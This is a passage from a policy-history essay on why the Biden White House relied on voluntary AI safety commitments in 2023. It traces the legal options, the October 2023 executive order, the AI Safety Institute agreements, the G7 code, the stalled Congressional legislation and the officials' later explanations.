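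The Federal Trade Commission could also have demanded confidential business information, since it can study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing. To do more than gather information, it would have had to argue that releasing the model without outside tests was an unfair practice. That means showing that the release was likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits did not outweigh it.

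The FTC had made similar arguments against companies with careless data security, and most of those cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits. A similar settlement could conceivably have required outside tests of an AI model. But the FTC would have had to bring a separate case against each company, and a judge might have doubted that consumer law covers the risk of a stranger using a model to make a weapon.

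A company's public promise would have made the FTC's case easier. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company made a claim that was important to consumers and likely to mislead those acting reasonably. If a company publicly promised outside testing and then skipped it, the FTC would have to prove only that the promise was deceptive, not that the law requires such testing. DWT pointed out in July 2023 that the FTC had treated broken public promises this way before. The FTC also showed it was willing to police claims about AI when it sued a company called Automators in August 2023 for exaggerating what its AI tools could do.

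An unnamed FTC official told The Washington Post that breaking the July commitments might count as deception. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, objected that the FTC was not a party to the agreement and had no authority over its subject. They misunderstood such a case, in which the FTC would be punishing a false statement to the public. It can do that without being a party to the agreement, just as it can sue a company over a false advertisement.

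They were right, though, that enforcement would be difficult. The July text does not specify how many outsiders must test a model, for how long or with what access, so a company that gave two consultants a week with its model could claim to have kept its promise. A judge might also find the promise immaterial because it was unlikely to affect which product consumers chose. The White House could not simply order the FTC to bring a case, because the FTC was an independent agency. This kind of enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise little and to word it vaguely, since a company that promises nothing about testing can't be sued for breaking a promise to test.

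Federal purchasing was the only one of the three that could have directly required outside testing. Biden could have told agencies to buy AI models only from developers that let independent experts test them before release. Courts generally ask whether such a condition has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing, and the Institute for Law & AI expected a safety condition on AI contracts to meet that standard. That may be too optimistic after the lawsuits over Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors. But a testing requirement is easier to defend than a rule about employees' health, because testing affects the quality of the product the government is buying.

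Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services to federal agencies, so refusing a condition on federal sales would have been expensive for them, but Inflection might not have minded losing federal business.

In July 2023, the government could have asked every leading developer about outside testing and required it of those that sold AI to federal agencies, but no existing law clearly let it require such testing for every frontier model before release. This lack of statutory authority is a good explanation of why the White House accepted companies' word on outside testing.

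### Why the power used in October was not used in July

A lack of legal authority does not explain why Biden waited until October to require reporting. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gave him the same power in July, so he could have announced a binding demand for test results alongside the voluntary commitments. He may have held back because the executive order was not ready, because his lawyers feared a legal challenge, or because the White House preferred to start with promises.

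The October order took a long time to prepare. The Associated Press article in Fortune described months of meetings before the drafting, including two at which Biden's cabinet discussed AI. The order runs to more than 100 pages, and Chilson counted 136 reports, plans and other products that it required from federal agencies. But the reporting requirement for models and clusters, including its thresholds, takes up less than one page of the Federal Register, and Biden could have signed it separately.

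A reporting requirement signed on 4 May, the day Biden met the four chief executives, would not have produced any reports by 21 July. Commerce took 88 days to send its survey after the October order, even though the bureau already had approval to carry out industry surveys under section 705. At that pace, the companies would have received the survey on 31 July. The time needed to draft the survey therefore explains why no reporting system was running in July, but not why Biden had not at least ordered one.

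Officials may not have known by then that section 705 was the right provision to use. In June they were still listing existing rules that might apply to AI, and that summer Biden asked his cabinet how to classify powerful models. Until they had settled on a law and a threshold, they had no order for him to sign. This lack of legal and technical preparation seems the most likely reason for much of the delay.

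Relying on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, carried legal risk. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress before they claim powers of great economic or political importance. On 30 June 2023, three weeks before the White House announced the voluntary commitments, the Court struck down Biden's plan to cancel student debt, which relied on broad wording in a law about national emergencies. That decision would have given White House lawyers good reason to be nervous about using the Act for AI. Mehra thought courts might apply the same doctrine to the AI order.

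Legal risk can't explain the timing by itself, because the court did nothing between July and October to make section 705 safer to use. It better explains why the order only required companies to provide information, since an order to delay a model's release would have been much easier to challenge in court. The July commitments may also have reduced the risk, because a company that had publicly promised to test its models and report the results would have looked foolish suing to keep those results from the Commerce Department.

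The administration left some powers unused even in October, which is the evidence for its reluctance. The order required scientists to follow a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA as a condition of federal research funding, but it attached no similar condition to the government's purchases of frontier models. *The White House Chapter*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the president could use contracts, grants, the Defense Production Act and emergency powers on AI. Biden used fewer of these powers on AI developers.

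Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they cooperate for national defense under a voluntary agreement approved by the president. Such an agreement could have given the July promise to share safety information a legal basis and removed one of the companies' reasons not to keep it. Another section lets agencies hire experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them more, which would have helped with the shortage that Zients described to Axios. The White House could have used both sections without waiting for Congress, but the July text used neither.

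Some of this may have been caution, since the administration had just spent two years defending a purchasing condition in court. But Buchanan later said, in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), that the administration had tried to take "a light touch on AI, including in the executive order". It did not take a light touch with Nvidia, whose chips it wanted to keep away from a rival country. But it wanted American companies to keep building frontier models, and demanding safety information interfered with that much less than requiring a license or imposing a delay would have.

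## July 2023 to January 2025: whether the commitments led to binding rules

When officials announced the eight promises in July 2023, they said that firmer measures would follow. Whether those measures arrived doesn't settle whether officials meant what they said, because an administration can want a law and fail to get it.

### What officials said the promises were for

The White House stated its intent most clearly in the July document, where it called the commitments a first step toward "binding obligations". According to the fact sheet that AGORA reproduces, the next steps were to be an executive order and bipartisan legislation.

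The White House alone made the statement about binding obligations. It appears before the list of promises, which is worded more cautiously and describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". A company could accept that phrase without accepting any particular law, because a policy regime can consist of guidance.

The list also contains the clause under which the companies "intend" to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues come into force. The clause sets no date, and no company promised to support such regulations, so the promises would continue if none came. The drafters didn't specify whose regulations would count, so a company that wanted to drop a promise could argue that a state law or the European Union's AI law had already replaced it.

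The clause is still some evidence that both sides expected regulation, since people planning for permanent self-regulation would have had little reason to mention regulation. But the clause also suited the companies, which would not want to be held to both a promise and a rule on the same subject.

Biden also called for new laws that day and promised to work with both parties on them, according to the White House transcript. He praised Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, for making AI a priority. He repeated proposals from his State of the Union address to limit the collection of personal data, ban advertising targeted at children, and require companies to put health and safety first, but he did not ask Congress to write the eight promises into law.

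In a September fact sheet, the White House described the promises as a bridge to "government action", a broader term than "binding obligations". Government action could mean a statute, but also an order telling agencies to write reports, a new testing laboratory or an agreement with other governments, none of which necessarily requires companies to do anything. The White House also dropped the July introduction from the text for the new signatories but kept the clause on duration.

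The change of wording may mean little, because officials said in the same September fact sheet that they were moving "urgently on regulatory action" and would continue to pursue legislation. But the new wording affects how to judge the result, since the administration could take plenty of government action and still fall far short of what it had announced in July.

Vice President Harris made the most forceful statement in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she called the voluntary commitments a "minimum" baseline and "an initial step toward a safer AI future with more to come". She said promises would not be enough because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies had historically put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and the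 stability of democracies. She added that she and Biden were committed to working with Congress to "codify" protections on AI and privacy.

Harris called the commitments inadequate without a law the day before she joined a British summit on AI safety, and politicians promise a lot on such occasions. But she was describing her own achievement, which makes her more believable. In its fact sheet for the trip, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the White House credited her May meeting with the chief executives for producing the commitments.

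People outside the government also expected further steps. Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote that the commitments "must lead towards future binding regulations" (Scharre, Depp and Fist, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of the signatory Inflection, called the announcement "a springboard and catalyst for doing more" (VentureBeat, *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*).

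These statements are convincing evidence that the administration saw the commitments as temporary. They are weaker evidence that it had a law in mind, because nobody described what a law on frontier models should contain.

### How much of the October order was binding

The administration fulfilled the first part of its promise when Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 specific tasks. Most of these tasks concerned the government's own work. The main binding requirement for developers was the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act.

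Biden described the order as stricter than it was. At the signing, he said it would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used" (Biden and Harris, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). The order only required them to report their test results. Biden may have been exaggerating for the occasion, or he may have wanted stricter rules than his lawyers could find authority for in existing law.

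Biden said that legislation was still needed in addition to the order ("We need Congress to act"), and he planned to meet Schumer's bipartisan group of senators the next day to make the same point. His specific requests were again about personal data and children.

The order and the measures that followed it reached the eight promises very unevenly.

| Promise of July 2023 | Nearest federal measure by January 2025 | What a company had to do |
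| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-team new models | Reporting under the October order | Report the results of any relevant tests it had run |
| Share information about dangers | The same reporting | Tell the Commerce Department, in confidence |
| Guard model weights | The same reporting | Describe how it protected them |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | None | Nothing |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Commerce Department work on labeling standards | Nothing |
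| Publish a report on each major model | None | Nothing |
| Research harms, and apply AI to social problems | Federal research and education programs | Nothing |

Companies were therefore legally required to report on three of the promises, but not to keep them. A company with weak protection for its model weights could comply by describing that protection accurately.

### Voluntary testing at the AI Safety Institute

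In her London speech, Harris announced the AI Safety Institute, which would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". The administration placed it inside NIST to supply the tests and testers the government had lacked in mid-2023.

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements with developers. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute would work with the companies on evaluating and reducing risks, and would suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

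Thirteen months after the July 2023 commitments, two of the seven companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to let the government test their models. These agreements went further than the July promise to use independent testers, which let each company choose its own. NIST described the evaluations as building on both the October order and the voluntary commitments. But the agreements were not legally binding either, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

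The institute could not demand a model from any other company or delay a release. But it gave officials practice at the work a binding rule would require, such as deciding what to test for and judging the results. That practice made a future law easier to write and enforce, but did not bring one closer to a vote.

### The promises become an international code

In July the White House had also promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. The following week, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that they planned to "expand and internationalise these commitments" through the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies that was already discussing generative AI under Japan's leadership.

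The G7 had its code by the time Biden signed the October order. The State Department claimed much of the credit in its *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), writing that the United States had "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments".

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats some of the wording of the July 2023 commitments. Under both texts, developers should check whether a model can "lower barriers to entry" for making weapons and whether it can copy itself. They should also have an insider-threat program as strong as the protection they give their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Both texts say a watermark should identify the model that made a piece of content but need not identify the user.

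*Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a scholarly article, credits more countries, describing the code as building on existing policies across the G7's members. Both accounts can be right, since a text that seven governments agreed on would reflect all of them, even if American officials had supplied much of the language.

The governments also asked for things the White House had not obtained. Under the code, developers should reduce the risks that their tests reveal, whereas in July 2023 the companies had promised only to run the tests. The code rules out systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Under the code, developers should also publish their policies for managing risk, and the G7 encouraged them to safeguard copyrighted material, which the July commitments had not covered.

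One likely reason for the stronger content is that the G7 did not need any company to sign the code before publishing it. The code is guidance that organizations can choose to follow, so publishing it committed no company to anything. In July, by contrast, seven companies had accepted a weaker text as their own. Some of them welcomed the G7 code, as Inflection AI did in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, but this was a weaker step than promising to follow it.

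The G7 also presented its code as temporary. It called on organizations to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, and it promised to develop ways to monitor compliance. The White House had never set up anything comparable. On 7 February 2025, more than two weeks after Biden left office, Hiroshima AI Process' *News & Updates* recorded the result, a reporting framework through which organizations that volunteer to follow the code can describe how they apply it.

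### Congress talks for eighteen months

In the autumn of 2023, Schumer held the nine "insight forums" he had promised. More than 150 experts took part, and the last forum, on national security, was on 6 December, according to Miller, Lennett and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (2024).

On 15 May 2024, thirteen months after Schumer first announced a plan for AI legislation, he and his three colleagues published a 31-page roadmap. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) observed in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap did not "propose or even contemplate a comprehensive AI law". The four senators listed themes they agreed on and left the legislation to the committees responsible for each subject.

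The members of the Senate AI Working Group seem to have doubted that Congress would pass much AI legislation soon. Their *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommended ideas for consideration "in the 118th Congress and beyond". That Congress had less than eight months left, and an election would take up much of that time.

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) documented advocacy groups' mostly hostile reaction to the Senate's AI roadmap. Critics complained that the roadmap called for $32 billion of spending on AI research and development but offered few firm proposals on safety or civil rights. IBM's chief executive praised it, but Damon Hewitt, who led a civil rights lawyers' group, compared it to a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement".

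Two of the critics had worked on AI in Biden's White House. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that compromise had removed accountability for companies from the roadmap. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the blueprint, complained that the senators had not tried to "consolidate or build on" what the executive branch had done. Both had an interest in seeing their own work continue. But if Venkatasubramanian was right, the senators were not using the administration's measures, including the voluntary commitments, as a basis for legislation.

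A few bills got further than the roadmap. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved one that would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, though testing would have remained voluntary, but the bill was never enacted. In the House, a bipartisan task force led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu published a report with 89 recommendations on 17 December 2024. It favored an incremental approach, in which existing agencies would deal with AI in the industries they already oversaw. The 118th Congress ended 17 days later without passing a law that required any company to test a frontier model, secure its weights or report on it.

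### A substitute for a law, or a first draft of one

Critics often argue that voluntary agreements make laws less likely, because politicians can point to the promises instead of legislating. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can "give the illusion" of significant action by a company that has changed nothing. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar criticism of Congress in a statement to Miller and Hendrix. They said that the insight forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" and had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process that the industry dominated.

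Kak and West were criticizing the forums, which Schumer had planned before the White House announced any commitments. The forums may well have delayed legislation, but that doesn't show that the commitments did.

The timing of the August 2024 testing agreements is better evidence for the critics. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that they came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial California bill on the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should be federal, though Congress was not close to writing any. A new agreement with a federal institute made that position look more reasonable. But Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement after telling California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill a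 month later, objecting chiefly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

There is little sign that the commitments reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate. Leading senators responded to the July announcement by calling for legislation, and Biden and Harris were still asking for it that autumn. Schumer's timetable had already slipped before the companies made their commitments, and the privacy bill had failed in 2022, when its opponents had no such commitments to cite.

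A narrower version of the criticism is more plausible. The voluntary commitments, and then the executive order, let Biden show progress on frontier models without fighting for a bill about them. When he asked Congress for something specific, it was privacy legislation. No document shows that officials reasoned this way, but it would help explain why the White House never published a draft bill even though it wanted new laws.

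The opposite argument is that the promises gave lawmakers a first draft. The wording of later documents is good evidence that officials, at least, used them as one. The list of dangers from the first promise reappeared in the October order's reporting requirement and, with additions, in the G7 code. The AI Safety Institute also presented its testing agreements as a continuation of the promises. Some of the resemblance would have existed anyway, because the same officials worked on several of these documents and leading companies were already testing for some of the same dangers. But by the end of July 2023 officials had wording that seven companies had accepted, which gave them a strong reason to reuse it.

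The commitments had their main effect outside Congress. Officials who reused them left their largest gap unfilled by never deciding what test result should stop a release. The G7 came closest by asking for "appropriate mitigation", but it left each developer to judge what was appropriate. The commitments probably did more to shape later measures than to prevent a law, but most of the measures they shaped were also voluntary.

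### Eighteen months of promises without a law

No law required companies to keep most of the eight promises in this period, so their compliance gives some idea of what voluntary commitments achieve alone. Wang and colleagues found that the sixteen signatories met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the study's cutoff, did worst with 13%.

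Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The researchers gave credit only for public evidence, so a zero does not mean that a company's security was poor. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, and they had not promised to publish them. But the result does show that the public could not tell whether most signatories were protecting their model weights as promised. Tim Fist of CNAS had already written in July 2023 that the commitments needed ways for companies to prove that they had met them, especially on security.

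The October order required any company above the threshold to report on three subjects, including weight security. These confidential reports could give officials information that the researchers could not find in public sources. The researchers recommended that each company publish an account of what it has done about each promise, for example six months after signing, which would be simpler and need no statute.

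### The order ends and the promises remain

Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024 after promising to repeal Biden's order. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about safety or working with the government, and the article quotes no reply from the other seven.

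IBM promised in September 2023 to have outside experts red-team its new models, but its statement later named "mandatory third-party audits" as an example of burdensome regulation. A company can consistently hold both positions, since a law would take away its control over who does the testing and how. But the statement suggests that IBM did not see its promise as preparation for a binding rule.

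The experts FedScoop interviewed did not expect companies to abandon the work. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought they would keep investing in many of the areas the commitments covered. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings predicted less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America thought companies would feel less need to be open about their training data and how they had considered their models' risks.

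Trump revoked the October order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. This removed the basis for the reporting requirement less than a year after the first survey went out. It did not affect the eight promises, which the companies had made themselves and no president could repeal. The promises were to last until regulation replaced them, and the revoked order had been the closest thing to such regulation at the federal level.

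## 2024 to 2026: how the officials later explained the choice

Most of the later explanation comes from Biden's special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, and his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. Buchanan's account changed with the circumstances. In June 2024 he stressed the legal powers the government lacked. In December 2024, five weeks after Harris lost the presidential election, he said the administration had tried to regulate AI lightly. In March 2025, after leaving office, he argued that officials need to know what a policy is for before they adopt it.

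Lack of authority is one of the five usual explanations for the voluntary commitments. In later interviews, officials gave two more, saying that they had not yet known what to require and that some of them had favored light regulation on principle.

| Speaker and date | Position at the time | Main explanation | What the speaker had reason to stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prabhakar, May and June 2024 | Biden's science adviser | Companies can act before Congress does, and nobody can yet test models well | The need for new laws and more research money |
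| Buchanan, June 2024 | White House special adviser on AI | The government has no legal power to require more | Congress's share of the responsibility, in an election year |
| Buchanan, December 2024 | The same post, with 42 days left | The administration preferred a light touch | How little a Republican successor would need to undo |
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Out of government | Officials knew too little to plan detailed rules | That doing little had been reasonable |

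The interviewers mostly asked about AI policy in general, so the answers relate only indirectly to the July 2023 commitments. Buchanan also started his job a month after the White House first met the chief executives, when the administration was probably already seeking promises.

### Powers the government did not have

In June 2024 Tammy Haddad, the host of the Washington AI Network podcast, asked Buchanan whether companies would ever have to explain where they got the material for their models. He replied that the government could not compel them to tell the public, and that what it could compel was "ultimately a congressional question". He also said that officials had discussed whether they should have new powers to require more secure AI systems, but did not have them yet. Officials wanted people to be able to see at a glance that AI had made a picture, but Buchanan said, "We don't have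 the authority to mandate that."

In each case he pointed to what the companies were doing voluntarily. They had included security in their commitments, they had made good progress on watermarks, and the public knew more about their training data than a year earlier.

This is the easiest of Buchanan's accounts to check, because he matched particular promises to particular missing powers. He was largely right that no federal statute let an agency order every AI developer to publish test results, protect its model weights or label its output. But he was describing the law as he understood it in June 2024, after a year of legal work. In June 2023 officials were still listing the rules that might apply to AI, so they can't have known exactly where their authority stopped when they began asking for promises.

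Buchanan also said the administration was using its executive powers "to the fullest", which was an exaggeration. For example, it had still not made outside testing a condition of selling frontier models to federal agencies. The claim was convenient five months before an election, because if the White House had done everything it could, only Congress could do more.

He was still polite about Congress. He recalled that Biden had hosted Schumer's group of four senators in the Oval Office the day after signing the October order, and described the meeting as bipartisan and collaborative. Few bills had moved since then, he said, because Congress had been busy with aid to Ukraine, choosing a House speaker and funding the government. "At some point we are going to need Congress," he added. By his account, the crowded agenda contributed more to the gridlock than opposition to AI rules did.

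### Asking the companies first

Prabhakar put more weight on speed. In an interview that Hendrix published as *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2024), she said that Biden and Harris had turned to AI in the spring of 2023 and been "very clear that we needed to move out". She listed the voluntary commitments as one part of that work, along with the executive order and talks with Congress and allies, but did not say why they were voluntary.

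Her handling of a different problem may help explain the 2023 choice. By mid-2024 image generators had made it very easy to produce fake nude pictures of real people, and her office had asked companies to help stop it. She told Hendrix that "the fastest response possible is really asking industry" to meet its responsibilities. In a late June interview, The Verge's *Biden’s top tech adviser says AI is a ‘today problem’* (2024), she said her office knew that legislation was "not going to happen overnight", and that companies were the ones who could act immediately. The White House had therefore approached payment processors, online platforms and device makers, each of which could make the abuse a little harder.

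The White House used the same method twice in about a year, and the second time Prabhakar said it did so because the method was fast and Congress was slow. The reasons were probably similar in 2023, though she was not talking about frontier models. Her example also shows how little a request can achieve. She said some payment processors were not enforcing their own terms of service, which already barred payments for such images.

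Prabhakar had held much the same view when the commitments were new, so hindsight can't explain it. In August 2023, within weeks of the announcement, she said that market pressure limits how far any company can go, however good its intentions, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023). She called the commitments "only one part of it" and said the executive branch and Congress both had to do their parts. Asked when the government would act, she said only "fast".

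The commitments did not come up in her interview with Steven Levy of WIRED, which Ben's Bites republished. She did tell Levy that the government had to "chart a different kind of relationship with industry" on AI, and she offered as a model its program to revive American chipmaking, in which companies decide which chips to make and where, and the government pays part of the cost. But the chip program had more than $50 billion to spend. In July 2023 the White House had little to offer AI companies except its endorsement, so it could not expect much in return.

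### Not knowing what to require

In March 2025, Ezra Klein of The New York Times came closest to asking why so much of the policy was voluntary. He told Buchanan that the administration had expected a transformative technology within a few years, yet had left nearly everything voluntary and demanded only safety data. Buchanan replied that there should be some humility about this, and that before acting, officials need "some understanding of what it is you're doing and why". He saw no inconsistency between expecting very powerful AI soon and lacking a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

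This problem differs from a shortage of government experts, because hiring more won't help quickly if nobody knows which test results predict harm.

Both officials had said in 2024 that knowledge was this limited. Prabhakar told Hendrix that people were "still in the early days" of learning how to judge whether a model is safe, and that the answer depends on its use. A model that is safe enough for inventing new forms of poetry may not be safe enough for giving medical advice. Companies sell the same general model for both uses, so a single safety standard would be too strict for poetry or too lenient for medical advice.

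Buchanan said on the podcast that a year or so earlier he would have thought it "basically impossible" to understand how these systems work inside. He said engineers have a theory of why a suspension bridge stays up, but the theory of neural networks is far less developed. At an event held by the think tank CSIS in December 2024, he said the companies' employees had told him that they had little expertise in how AI might be used in biology and were grateful for government specialists. Both sides in the negotiations over the commitments therefore lacked some of the knowledge needed for a good test of weapons risks.

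Prabhakar recalled that in mid-2023 people were still speculating about what the first large-scale damage from generative AI would be. A year later she thought it had been fake nude images, especially of women and girls. The July 2023 promise on testing covered societal risks such as bias and discrimination as well as security threats, but it applied only to models stronger than any then available. Prabhakar pointed out that the image problem did not depend on big advances in capability, so a law that made the testing promise compulsory would have done little about it. Testing for weapons risks could still be right, since a rare disaster can matter more than a common abuse, but the example supports Buchanan's point that officials in 2023 could not see clearly what they were regulating.

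One good objection to this explanation is that European governments knew no more about AI than the Americans and passed a binding law anyway. Buchanan himself observed in June 2024 that the European Union had left many of the details of its AI Act to a new office. The EU had created the legal duties first and planned to work out their exact content later. A government that can pass such a law does not have to rely on promises while it is uncertain. Biden could not do this without Congress, so his lack of authority limited him more than uncertainty did.

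The other objection comes from Buchanan's own reasoning. He told Klein that restricting chip sales to China was an exception because it was worth doing early however the technology developed. The same would be true of some duties on American companies. Stolen model weights are a problem in almost any future in which AI is powerful, and a government that is unsure what to regulate has more reason to demand information from companies, as the administration did in October 2023.

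### Whether anyone could control the models

Prabhakar had a deeper doubt about whether rules on models could work at all. The Verge's interviewer suggested that controls might have to be built into hardware, because anyone can download some models and run them at home. She replied that a model is "a collection of weights" and that controlling it is "not like controlling nuclear materials". She compared the attempt to holding water in your hand.

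She also thought that success would have a drawback. A tool that helps design cancer drugs can also help design biological weapons, and finding holes in software helps both attackers and defenders. A rule that kept such tools from criminals might also keep them from researchers. She did not claim to know how this would turn out.

She was more confident about regulating what people do with AI. Fraud is already illegal whether or not the criminal uses a chatbot, so she thought the problem was enforcing the law when AI lets people break it on a larger scale. An official with these views would not be in a hurry to license models, and might well accept voluntary commitments while agencies enforced existing law.

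Her argument is stronger against some rules than others. A model is hard to control once its weights are public, but a handful of companies were training the strongest models, and they kept most of those weights private. The government did not need to control every copy of a model to require these companies to test it before release. She also called this her personal view, gave it a year after the commitments, and did not connect it to the 2023 decision.

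### The case for a light touch

Buchanan made the positive case for light regulation at CSIS on 9 December 2024. His host, Gregory Allen, asked whether Biden's AI policy had changed direction. An earlier speaker had said that the October 2023 order and a national security memorandum from the autumn of 2024 read as if two different administrations had written them, since the memorandum put much more weight on adopting AI quickly. Buchanan said the same people had written both. He denied that safety and speed conflict, saying "you can go faster when you go safer". He said the best way to get both was usually through standards that are not regulations, and that the administration had followed this approach.

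He took his evidence from the history of transport. He said early railroads had many accidents until companies and the government worked together on safety standards, after which trains ran faster and accidents fell. He thought aviation had followed the same course.

The history of railroads and aviation supports Buchanan's claim that safety can speed a technology up, but not his preference for voluntary standards. American railroad companies agreed on a standard automatic coupler in 1887, but many were slow to install it. Congress made automatic couplers and air brakes compulsory in 1893. In aviation, a 1926 law gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots and certify aircraft, and much of the industry had asked for it. In both cases a law followed voluntary efforts, which is closer to what the White House promised in July 2023 than to what Buchanan defended in December 2024.

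He also argued that the government had less influence over frontier AI because private companies were inventing and paying for it. The Defense Department had funded nuclear weapons, radar, the early internet and much of the early work on microprocessors, which had let the government shape those technologies and understand them "better than many in the government understand frontier AI", he said. The government had "very little control" over what the AI companies released.

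Buchanan called it "wonderful" that private industry had taken over this kind of innovation at no cost to taxpayers. The change also helps explain why the White House negotiated. A government that pays for a technology can write safety requirements into the contract, but in 2023 the White House was dealing with companies that did not need its money.

### Competition with China

Both officials talked about competition with China. Prabhakar complained in June 2024 that Congress had cut federal research spending while China announced a 10% increase. Buchanan, who had helped develop the 2022 restrictions on chip sales, told CSIS that the 2024 memorandum was meant to speed up American AI and keep the country's lead.

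Neither of them said that the commitments were voluntary because of China. When The Verge suggested to Prabhakar that companies were using Chinese competition as an argument against regulation, she said that was not really what she was hearing. She was astonished by how often the industry said, "Please do regulate us." She may have been too generous to the companies, but she was clearly not making the argument about China herself.

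The timing also weakens this explanation. The chip restrictions were nine months old when the companies made their promises. Buchanan told Klein that the restrictions bought the United States some room, and in the podcast he said he was not worried about China getting ahead, because American companies were leading on every measure. If the administration believed it was protecting a lead, competition was a weaker reason to avoid rules at home. A modest reporting duty would hardly have ended that lead, and the White House imposed one in October 2023. Concern about China probably made officials reluctant to delay new models, but it is much less likely to be why they made testing and security voluntary.

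### Before and after the election

In 2023 the White House promised "binding obligations" and later described the commitments as a bridge to government action. But in December 2024 Buchanan took pride in how little the administration had regulated. He may have been describing the policy in words that the next administration would like.

Buchanan had a clear motive for stressing that the programs were voluntary, because Trump had promised to revoke the October order. He told CSIS that he expected "far more continuity than not continuity" and was happy to help the new team. He called the AI Safety Institute "totally non-regulatory" and its work with companies "100 percent voluntary", and said he couldn't see why both parties would not support it. He also described the G7 code as non-regulatory and traced it to the companies' commitments. These descriptions were accurate, but Buchanan was presenting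 the lack of binding force as a reason to keep the programs, whereas Harris had treated it as a shortcoming in 2023.

His description of the October order changed most clearly. In June 2024 he said that it used a "wartime authority" to hold companies accountable and make sure they were testing their models. In December he said that the administration had taken a light touch "including in the executive order". Each description was exaggerated in a way that suited the moment. The order did regulate companies, by compelling them to report any tests they had run, but it didn't make sure that they tested their models.

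Buchanan already favored a light touch before the election. In June, when his party still hoped to keep the White House, Haddad asked him whether the government would set limits on frontier models. Buchanan answered that he did not think it wanted to be "unduly limiting the potential of AI". Biden had shown a trace of the same attitude on 21 July 2023 when, according to the White House transcript, he introduced the promises as "voluntary commitments for responsible innovation", a phrase that treats innovation as something to guide rather than hold back.

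The light-touch and bridge explanations are also compatible, because an administration can want binding rules eventually and want them to be modest. In one conversation in June 2024, Buchanan opposed undue limits and also said that Congress would have to act. Even in March 2025 he told Klein that the new team would have to decide how to "calibrate" regulation as the technology advanced, so he had not given up on rules. The change after the election was mostly one of emphasis. The White House had probably never wanted strict rules on frontier models, which would help to explain why it never drafted a bill to impose them.

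### The officials who have said little

Bruce Reed would be the best witness, because his office negotiated the text. He is now head of AI at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to Tech Policy Press' biographical note *Bruce Reed*. He does not appear to have explained since leaving office why the commitments were voluntary. If he does, he will have reasons to favor one explanation over another, because he has returned to an organization whose leader distrusted the commitments from the beginning.

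Jeff Zients does not appear to have explained the choice either. Buchanan has twice credited him with insisting on speed, but that is second-hand. Zients's comments to Axios on the day of the announcement are still better evidence of his thinking than anything others have said about it since.

Kamala Harris, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former national security adviser Jake Sullivan also seem not to have addressed the question since the administration ended. Alondra Nelson and Tim Wu have criticized parts of American technology policy, but they left the White House early in 2023, before the negotiations, so neither was there when it chose voluntary commitments.

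### How much the later accounts prove

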